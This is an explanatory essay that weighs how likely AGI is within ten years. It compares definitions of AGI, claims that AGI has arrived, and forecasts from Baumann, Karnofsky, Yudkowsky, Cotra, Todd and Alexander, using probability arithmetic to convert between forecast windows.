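# The probability of artificial general intelligence within ten years, and the case that it is negligible

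## The claim and what counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A small group of researchers took up the idea during the 1990s slump in the field known as the "AI winter", because they wanted to build thinking machines, not just programs that play chess. Musser recounts this history in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Governments and investors now also ask when AGI will arrive, and the answers people give in 2026 range from "it is already here" to "perhaps not this century".

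Tobias Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) is a short post on one part of that question. Baumann, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, was responding to "short timelines", the view that AGI has a non-negligible chance of arriving very soon. Some rationalists (a community, centred on the website LessWrong, that tries to reason better about uncertain questions) and some effective altruists (people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good) held this view. Baumann made it specific enough to argue against by stating it as the hypothesis that AGI is "10% likely to be built in the next 10 years". His own estimate was at most 1–2%.

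Baumann remarked that the precise definition of AGI did not matter much for his purposes. That was reasonable in late 2018, when no machine came close to meeting any serious definition, but it no longer is. As of 2026, AGI has existed for several years, is a year or two away, or is decades away, depending on the definition. The choice of definition can therefore change the probability by much more than the difference between 2% and 10%.

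### What the sentence leaves open

David Manheim, a researcher who works on forecasting and catastrophic risk, complained in a comment on the post that Baumann had not defined the question clearly, and added that nobody else had either. He listed five dates that people might have in mind:

- when someone must have solved the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) to prevent a runaway failure, assuming a moderately fast takeoff
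- when a single AI surpasses the best human performance in every domain
- when all AI systems taken together can do more than any one person
- when one specific AI can do more than one average person
- when people stop finding strange edge cases to show that AI has not really overtaken humans

Manheim saw good arguments for a 10% probability of AGI within ten years if it is defined by the alignment deadline, or by pooling all AI systems and comparing them with one person. He thought most AI experts who talked about fifty years were picturing a single system, measured against either the average person or the best. If AGI is defined as the end of the edge cases, he saw good arguments for a probability of almost zero over the next century. The gap between these probabilities comes from the definition used, since his beliefs about the technology were the same for each.

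Baumann's definition of "human-level AI" in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* requires a system to match humans at "any" mental task, so one that proves theorems and writes software but fails at a single ordinary task does not qualify. Baumann notes that machines have different strengths from people (they were already superhuman at chess and Go while lacking common sense), so by the time an AI matches humans at the last remaining task, it will be far ahead of them at most others. Human-level AI in this sense would therefore come at the end of the transition to powerful AI rather than the start. A definition that requires only "most tasks" is much easier to meet, and a system might meet it years earlier.

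One attempt to measure the unevenness compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten domains of human cognition taken from psychology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a serious deficit in long-term memory. Those models are old by now, but the example shows why an average can mislead anyone who wants to know whether AI can do "any task", since that depends only on the worst score.

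The phrase "a human" is also ambiguous. Proving a hard theorem is an intellectual task that some human can do, so the literal standard is the best person at each task. But many readers take the phrase to mean an ordinary person, which the wording also allows.

Baumann also did not specify whether one system has to do everything. This began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model that OpenAI was releasing to the public, formalised and checked the proof. Together, the two models look more general than either alone. The internal model also met Baumann's condition that somebody build the system. Nobody outside OpenAI could use it, but Baumann did not require that.

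His definition also sets no limit on cost, so an AI that needed a million dollars of computing to write a decent letter would still count. The word "intellectual" excludes physical work, so a machine that cannot lay bricks can be AGI. Some older proposals included physical work, such as Steve Wozniak's test of whether a robot can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

Baumann favoured another definition, under which AGI exists when autonomous machines contribute at least half of the global economy. He conceded that this usage was nonstandard. Ordinary software does not count, because the machines have to make their own decisions in some relevant sense. The definition avoids the need to identify exactly when a very unhuman kind of mind becomes "human-level", but it mixes what AI can do with what people let it do. Baumann noticed this, and suggested that if capable AI went unused,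 one could ask what share of the economy it would take over if people deployed it.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that are often combined in such definitions: a capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and society changes measurably. The gaps between stages can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors, though software spreads faster than wiring. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

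### The definitions behind current forecasts

The target in the largest surveys of AI researchers is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same term for machines that match or beat a typical person in most professions, which is a weaker standard. Sarma and colleagues give both definitions in different chapters.

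Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job, so the technology itself is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, which takes longer than invention. This explanation is weak because the survey's organisers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so most of the gap seems to come from the wording.

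The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasting) and members of the public, uses a more careful definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if people improve with AI's help.

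This definition is about as precise as any available, but it has weaknesses. The 10% of tasks it leaves out could be the ones that make a lawyer or an engineer worth hiring. A footnote to the same article gives a stricter definition, under which AI must beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panellists are also forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which depends on their judgement rather than on a measurement.

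The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the term "Top-Expert-Dominating AI". Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and also as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The group distinguishes it from the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That milestone would not amount to AGI because it concerns a single profession, but the group expects it to speed up later progress.

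Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. His co-founder Demis Hassabis requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether an AI with only the knowledge of 1911 could come up with general relativity. Hardly any human would pass it. The two co-founders therefore use "AGI" for systems that could arrive years apart.

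The table compares these definitions with Baumann's, with "any task" read literally. It also includes transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

| Definition | What has to be true | Compared with "any intellectual task a human can do" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | One agent can do what people can typically do mentally | Easier |
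| LEAP panel's AGI | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times human cost | Mostly easier, though the price cap and commercial release could delay it |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | About as hard |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Harder: adds physical work and a price |
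| Half the world economy | Autonomous machines contribute at least 50% of output | Probably later: needs wide deployment, but tolerates gaps in ability |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as farming or industry did | Could come before or after |

### Claims that AGI already exists

Some people now think AGI has already arrived. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* says that even people who are fairly relaxed about existential risk often have timelines of "ten years or five years or negative two months".

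The most prominent claims that AGI has arrived came with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "in some ways" the world was in "the AGI era now". He added that perhaps the previous model had crossed most people's threshold, or Astra had, or the next one would. Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year, and in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang has a commercial interest in such claims, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors.

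These claims mostly lack a definition of AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, concludes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman came closer in the interview. He described AGI as "this almost blurry thing", in effect a point in time that people had expected to agree on but did not, and said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. That is a sensible goal, but it is not the same as the ability to do any intellectual task.

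Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, does have a definition, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AI had already met it. Musser explains that this view treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The distinction is a good one, and it shows why the claim does not affect Baumann's, since Baumann counts a system as AGI only if it is both general and performs at human level.

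It is harder to judge whether Astra meets Baumann's definition than whether Huang has shown that it does. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. People fail some of these tasks too, so a score below 100% does not rule it out. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, has used Astra and finds it faster than he is, but lacking a creative spark. Nobody has shown that Astra can do every intellectual task a human can, and its uneven scores give some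 reason to doubt that it can.

The outcome of the 2018 dispute depends largely on which definition of AGI is used. If generality alone is enough, the event to which Baumann gave a 1–2% probability happened within about five years, but under the definition he wrote down, the question is still open.

### Two windows, and how to convert between them

Baumann was writing in 2018 about the ten years ending in late 2028. Today, "AGI within ten years" refers to the period from December 2026 to December 2036. These are different claims, so a person can consistently think that 2% was a reasonable estimate in 2018 and that 50% is reasonable now.

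Forecasts also cover periods of other lengths, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. The simplest method assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that if AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance *h* of arriving each year. The chance of no AGI within *n* years is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance that it arrives in that time is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If the annual hazard is constant, a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years implies a 5.1% chance within the first ten. The chance of no AGI over twenty years is 0.9, so over ten years it is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949. The annual hazard is about 0.5%. Similarly, 10% in ten years becomes 19% in twenty. Halving the twenty-year probability is a good approximation only when that probability is small. For example, 80% in twenty years is 55% in ten, not 40%.

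One reader of Baumann's post pointed out that the estimate he had linked to, from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was at least 10% within twenty years, not ten. If the yearly chance is constant, 10% over twenty years is about 5% over ten, which is much closer to Baumann's own estimate than the 10% he set out to refute.

The same reader guessed that 1–2% in ten years might translate into 5–10% in twenty. A constant hazard gives only 2–4%. The reader's figures require AGI to be about four times as likely to arrive in the second decade as in the first. That is a reasonable belief, since research builds on itself and good results attract funding, but it is an assumption about AI that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Compared with a constant hazard, a rising hazard puts less of the twenty-year probability in the first ten years, and a falling hazard puts more of it there.

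Conditional forecasts need one more step. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, which at a constant hazard is roughly 15% for the present window. (Multiplying medians is crude, but it will do for a comparison.)

The method breaks down when a forecast depends on current conditions. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. At a constant hazard, even the lower figure implies about a 98% chance within ten years. It would be wrong to attribute that number to them, because their estimate leans heavily on a recent acceleration in AI research. If the acceleration faded in 2027, the hazard for later years would fall.

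## Why some writers gave AGI within ten years serious weight

Baumann linked to several texts as examples of the view he was arguing against, but at least two of them do not put 10% on AGI within ten years. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave at least 10% to transformative AI within twenty years. Raemon (2018), in the LessWrong post *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, gave no percentages but wrote that ten years "seems plausible", twenty "quite possible" and thirty "quite likely". He admitted that an embarrassing share of this view came from what smart people he respected seemed to think.

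Still, some people held the view Baumann was attacking. On his website, one commenter on *Thoughts on short timelines* defended a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, and another gave at least 20% by 2030.

### An estimate built on conversations

Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much money to put into AI risk. His claim is weaker than the one Baumann attacked because it allows more time, until 2036, and because it is about transformative AI, which need not be AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up science dramatically would count as transformative, even if it could not do most of what people do.

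Karnofsky called the 10% figure "moderately robust", and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%. That minimum is lower than Baumann's estimate.

Surveys and trend lines played a small part in the estimate. In the survey he thought most useful, leading AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought.

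Karnofsky relied much more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.) The main issue was how many separate discoveries AI still needed. Reading papers, choosing research questions and designing experiments might each require a fundamentally different algorithm, in which case progress would come one speciality at a time, or a few general methods, lightly adapted, might be enough for all of them. Karnofsky thought that most of AI's history fitted the first possibility and that recent results pointed towards the second. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had helped to cut the error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. The same broad approach had also worked for speech, Go and Atari games. He thought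 there was a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough.

His advisers and three other researchers then listed the "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. It was not clear that the list was very long, or that any problem on it would take many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, though he acknowledged that the group might have missed some problems. Taken together, the researchers' guesses came to 10% or more within twenty years.

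Baumann described the 10% figure as commonly resting on ignorance about the future, but Karnofsky rejected that reasoning, writing that being unable to prove a probability is very low does not make it reasonably high. He also said what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems, or lower guesses from his advisers. He did not give 10% to every uncertain prediction, and put the chance of meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% at most.

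An outsider could check very little of this. Karnofsky's conversations were private, and his advisers were friends who, as he said himself, were not a representative sample. People who choose to work at the frontier of a field probably tend to think the field is advancing. Karnofsky acknowledged that his post could not be very convincing to strangers. The post is decent evidence that well-informed people took the possibility seriously in 2016, but much weaker evidence that the right probability was 10% rather than, say, 4%.

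### Why nobody would see it coming

The best-known argument of the period, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), gives no numerical estimate. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against the idea that researchers could put off work on AI alignment until AGI was visibly close. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires as smoke entered the room. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but is useful because everybody who hears it knows that reacting is socially acceptable. He expected there to be signs that AGI was approaching, but never one that would make it socially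 acceptable to react in the way a fire alarm does.

Yudkowsky began his argument with two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that people say "fifty years" when they do not know how to do something, and that not knowing how feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two.

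Most people are also in a worse position to predict an invention than Wright or Fermi were. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, so a typical researcher's sense that the problem is hopeless is weak evidence about the leading project.

Research tools also improve quickly. Yudkowsky asked how far back one had to go before a single computer science graduate with current tools could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five years. Researchers who judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels today are therefore estimating how long it would take with today's tools, which nobody will be using by then.

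Yudkowsky then argued that the confident sceptics had no model of progress to support their view. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named scores of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result was 50–60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%, uncomfortably close to refuting the prediction. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who can say what AI will not do in ten years should find it easy to say what it will not do in two.

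Impressive results would not settle how close AGI is, because when a machine first does something that seemed to need intelligence, the task may just have been easier than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was about chess. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, which beat a top Go player in 2016, reflected more general techniques, but he could not tell whether such a victory comes ten years before AGI or fifty. He expected each later milestone to be just as arguable.

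### Whether this supports a number

Some of the history is shakier than it sounds. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, went back over the cases. The only evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech that Wright himself gave in 1908, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. He may have misremembered it, or simply have been venting in 1901. Fermi's case is odder. He had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when someone asked what he meant, said ten percent. A forecaster who gives 10% to many things should see about one in ten of them happen, so one hit does not show that Fermi was a bad forecaster. (It does show what can happen to people who dismiss a 10% chance.)

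A bigger problem is how the cases were selected, since anyone who searches the history of technology for embarrassing predictions will find some, even if experts are usually right. Aird also pointed out that the atomic bomb surprised the world largely because governments built it in wartime secrecy, while AI companies in 2020 were fairly open. They have since become less open. OpenAI, for example, has not released its Navier–Stokes model.

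The panel's silence also shows less than Yudkowsky wanted. It is good evidence that the panellists could not say exactly what would remain impossible after two years of progress. But they could still be right that a very impressive achievement is out of reach, even if they could not name the least impressive one that is. For example, we can rule out a twenty-minute marathon in ten years' time without knowing exactly how fast a human could run one by then.

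Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning, made a related point in the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. She wrote that a secret lab far ahead of everyone else is always possible, but that a lack of evidence for one is weak evidence against it. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, and she would not expect that if the best unpublished work were far ahead of the best published work. She had no date of her own for strong AI and was confident only that it would not arrive in five to ten years without ideas beyond those published by 2017.

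Even if Yudkowsky was right about everything, and nobody in 2017 could know that AGI was far away, that only removes a reason for a very low probability. Arriving at a specific probability also requires a starting distribution over dates. Another commenter on the essay proposed spreading 95% almost evenly over the next century and leaving 5% for later. This gives about 9.5% for the first ten years, almost exactly the figure Baumann was disputing. But the result depends on the choice of a century. Spreading the same 95% over five centuries gives the first decade 1.9%, which is Baumann's estimate, and the essay gives no reason to prefer either period. In the discussion of *Against AGI Timelines*, a later LessWrong post, one participant remarked that there is no default distribution that a person needs special confidence to reject. That objection applies equally to anyone who wants 10% as the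 default.

A different comment on the essay makes the argument more quantitative. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should expect to need twenty more rolls, and you should still expect that just before the 1 appears. So a forecaster who says AGI is "decades away" right up until it arrives may have made no mistake. By the same reasoning, a forecast of "fifty years" can leave a far from negligible chance of AGI within ten, which people who make that forecast tend to miss. If the expected wait is fifty years and the chance is the same every year, that chance is 2%, and the probability of AGI within ten years is about 18%.

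This depends on AGI being like the die. The comparison is reasonable if the field lacks only one insight, which somebody could have next year. If twenty problems remain and each can be solved only after the one before it, the chance in the early years is close to zero, and "fifty years" does mean "not in the next ten". Karnofsky and his advisers had been trying to work out which was true. Yudkowsky would reply that nobody knows, and in 2017 that was probably correct. Even so, the probability could be anywhere between Baumann's figure and something well above 10%.

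### The argument from computing power

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, argued in a 2018 talk called "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" that we could not. Like Yudkowsky, he put the burden of proof on people who said "not soon", but he also cited a trend. By OpenAI's count, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year, and neural networks had kept improving as they got more of it. A commenter on Baumann's post cited the same growth rate as evidence for a 10% chance of AGI within ten years.

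The trend could not have lasted for all ten years of Baumann's window. At that pace, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would need more than ten billion times as much computing by 2028. Even if chips became a thousand times cheaper, it would cost more than $10 trillion. But Brockman's argument depended only on the trend lasting a few more years, and on the fact that nobody could say what networks a thousand times larger would be unable to do. A sceptic could instead take the need for ever more computing as a sign that the method was reaching its limits, and in 2018 it was hard to tell who was right.

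In a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was also at OpenAI, suggested thinking about what more computing might achieve by looking at what evolution had achieved with brains of different sizes. Going from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans takes six steps, each very roughly a tenfold increase in computation. At the growth rate of the time, AI was gaining about one such step a year.

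The comparison also suggests why progress might look slow until late. To people, the single step from ape to human on this ladder looks far larger than the two steps from insect to lizard. An AI halfway up would be like a rat, and would fail at almost every intellectual task anyone would test it on. So unimpressive results in 2018 were weaker evidence against short timelines than they seemed.

The ladder is a crude way to predict dates. Elephants have larger brains than people, and the comparison counts the computing that a finished brain does but leaves out the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took to find the design. An AI developer also has to do some kind of search. But a commenter on *Thoughts on short timelines* who expected AGI fairly soon argued that because natural selection built human intelligence bit by bit, there was probably no special ingredient to find, and more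 computing and larger networks would provide most of what AGI required. Brian, another commenter, replied that getting all the separate skills to work together might be the hardest part.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of reasoning into a model in 2020. The model uses biological comparisons to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) reports that the original results were about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and says these were close to her overall view at the time. Karnofsky also used the 2036 deadline. Assuming a constant hazard rate, 15% over the sixteen years from 2020 is just under 10% over the first ten. A published calculation therefore supported a figure close to the 10% that Baumann had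 rejected, although it was for transformative AI and started two years later than his.

### From "nobody can rule it out" to "the trend gets there"

By 2025 the people who took short timelines seriously were making a different kind of case. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published an article that March arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, restates its core claim, which was that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028:

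- pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text by predicting what comes next
- reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for right answers or finished tasks
- test-time compute, which means letting the model reason for longer before it answers
- agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps

This is much easier to check than a private conversation about open problems. If larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models in 2025, anyone could have seen that Todd was wrong about pretraining. As of October 2026, all four were still working. About half of his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of the year had proved too low, and the rest were roughly on track.

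A case with four drivers is stronger than a case with one, because progress can continue if one of them stalls. The drivers are not fully independent, however, because the first three all use chips and a shortage of computing would slow them together. If the drivers keep working, models will keep getting better, but they may still not be good enough by 2030 to do everything a person can. To argue that they will be, one has to say what models still can't do and how quickly they are closing that gap. Todd (2025), in a survey of what five kinds of experts believed, claimed only that AGI before 2030 seemed to be within the range of expert opinion, "even if many disagree".

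Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* (2026) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving, given that it hasn't already, is constant between 2034 and 2045, his estimates imply about a 56% chance by the end of 2036.

Alexander argues that AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer quantum physics questions that demand more than most office jobs do. But it is held back because it gets confused, makes things up, has a poor grasp of its situation and is bad at pursuing a goal over time. He thinks these faults are shrinking at a rate one can roughly measure. The evaluation group METR tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a human, and this length has grown exponentially.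 Alexander expects the trend to cross human level towards the early end of his range. He admits that he has only a subjective impression that the qualities METR does not measure are improving about as fast.

His reasons for doubt are more specific than any the 2018 writers could have offered. AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, but he says nobody knows how much extra research talent helps when computing power is scarce. It could come later if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress, or if AI needs a real ability to keep learning and its developers have only clumsy substitutes. Progress might also be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less material to learn from. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

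Alexander's definition of AGI is easier to meet than Baumann's "any intellectual task", because it leaves out a tenth of knowledge-work jobs. It is also much easier to meet than the economic definition Baumann preferred. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 but automates more than half of jobs only by the late 2030s. Under a definition that requires machines to account for half of the economy, his most likely date could therefore fall just outside the ten-year window.

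Between 2018 and 2026, the default assumption in these arguments changed. The earlier writers said that AGI might be near because nobody could show that it was far. Todd and Alexander say that measured trends lead to something like AGI within about a decade, and then list what might stop them. This is a better kind of argument because its predictions can be proved wrong along the way. But if the trends slow, or if the tasks that METR and others measure turn out to be the easy ones, most of the case fails, whereas almost no result would refute Yudkowsky's argument.

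Some of these writers still defer to other people's judgment. Raemon worried in 2018 that the people he trusted might all be copying one another. Alexander says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and that he prefers the later dates of one of its forecasters to the earlier dates of another "partly for cowardly Outside View reasons". The group does publish its models, so readers can check them for mistakes.

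Estimates have risen so far that a 10% chance of AGI within ten years would now count as sceptical among these writers. Helen Toner, in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, points out that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should itself be jarring. A 2022 post, *AGI x-risk timelines*, urged readers to treat a 10% chance of AGI within ten years as "crunch time". Its author's 2026 update, *AI risk timelines*, applies the 10% to a single year. If that chance stayed the same every year, it would come to 65% over ten years.

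Yudkowsky predicted that some experts would insist AGI was far off no matter how close it came. In 2017 he imagined them pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. He also expected it to remain hard to guess how many insights AGI still required. He was only partly right about that, because forecasters in 2026 have much more to work with than he expected, though he would presumably add that this could be because AGI is near.

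## The 2018 argument that the chance was 1–2%

*Thoughts on short timelines* touches on ignorance, experts and markets, but its main argument is about the pace of AI research. Baumann wrote it as ordinary prose. It is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. If AGI were ten years away, ground-breaking results would be appearing all the time.
2. There has been no such result since AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.
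3. So the current rate of progress is too slow, and AGI within ten years would require a large acceleration.
4. AI will not vastly speed up AI research until it is highly intelligent itself.
5. Technologies that attract heavy investment improve smoothly, so a sudden jump is unlikely.
6. AI already attracts a lot of interest and money, so more of either will not speed up progress by orders of magnitude.
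7. Talented researchers may be the main bottleneck, and money cannot simply buy more of them.

Baumann distinguished the belief that the current rate of progress is enough to reach AGI by 2028 from the belief that progress will speed up in time. A person can agree that 2017 and 2018 were unimpressive years and still expect AGI by 2028, because the impressive results might come only near the end of that period. He therefore needed separate reasons to rule out an acceleration, and premises 4 to 7 give them.

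An estimate of 1–2% therefore needs strong support. Progress might speed up because AI starts doing AI research, because somebody makes a sudden breakthrough, or because the field gets more money and people, and any one of these could be enough. If each has an independent 3% chance of producing AGI within ten years, and steady progress has a 1% chance, the total is almost 10%, the figure Baumann was arguing against. For the total to be 2%, the four chances have to average about half a percent. Baumann gave no such breakdown, but showing that each possibility is unlikely would not be enough to support his estimate.

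### The quiet years after AlphaGo

Baumann used "ground-breaking" to mean milestones on the way to general intelligence, as opposed to good machine learning papers. His example was strong transfer between domains, such as a system that trains on a single game and then plays many other board or video games well. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but had to learn each game from scratch, so it did not show this kind of transfer.

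Others also thought the field had lost momentum. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, argued that the excitement of 2014 to 2016 had faded, although the main research conference was still oversold. In the same post, reprinted by VentureBeat as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he complains that DeepMind had shown nothing breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero, which had come out only seven months earlier. He also notes that Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018, but tweet frequency is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Over the same two years, Raemon came to find AGI within ten years plausible. In *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, he says that his guess in 2016 had been "anywhere from 25-100 years".

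How much a period without breakthroughs should lower someone's estimate depends on how often breakthroughs would be expected if AGI were near. Suppose (the rates are invented) that ground-breaking results arrive at random, on average once a year if AGI is coming by 2028 and once a decade if it isn't. The chance of seeing none in the 2.7 years after AlphaGo is then about 7% if AGI is coming by 2028 and 76% if it isn't, so someone who started with a 10% estimate should drop to about 1%. If breakthroughs would come only every two years on average with AGI on the way, the same person should drop to just under 4%. Baumann's estimate therefore follows if breakthroughs would come at least yearly when AGI is near, but he gave no argument for that rate.

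He also thought AlphaGo "wasn't that exceptional". A stricter standard makes the lack of breakthroughs weaker evidence against AGI within ten years, because if almost nothing counts as ground-breaking until a few years before AGI, 2018 would have looked quiet either way.

The best reply from readers at the time was that progress in AI has no agreed scale. One reader pointed out that taking the logarithm of any measure, or exponentiating it, can make the same data look very different. For example, when a system's accuracy goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, a graph of accuracy shows progress almost stopping, while a graph of the logarithm of the error rate shows it continuing at a constant pace. The reader preferred Christiano's suggested comparison with animal brains, by which AI was progressing quickly.

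Matthew, the commenter who had argued from natural selection, thought almost all the progress relevant to intelligence had happened in the previous ten years, while Brian thought the graphs had been roughly straight for decades. Matthew answered that a straight line can hide a jump in usefulness, because a system that almost works is worth much less than one that works. Brian doubted this and gave the example of machine translation, which people had used for decades and used more as it improved.

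If there is no agreed scale, Baumann can't say it is "clear" that the rate at the time was too slow, and his opponents can't say it was fast enough.

### Hanson's estimate of the distance left

For a numerical estimate, Baumann pointed to the economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that in twenty years the part of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he put the same question to other experts, mostly at conferences and workshops. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, to avoid counting only the areas that had turned out well. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings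 said that constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson concluded that at current rates human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

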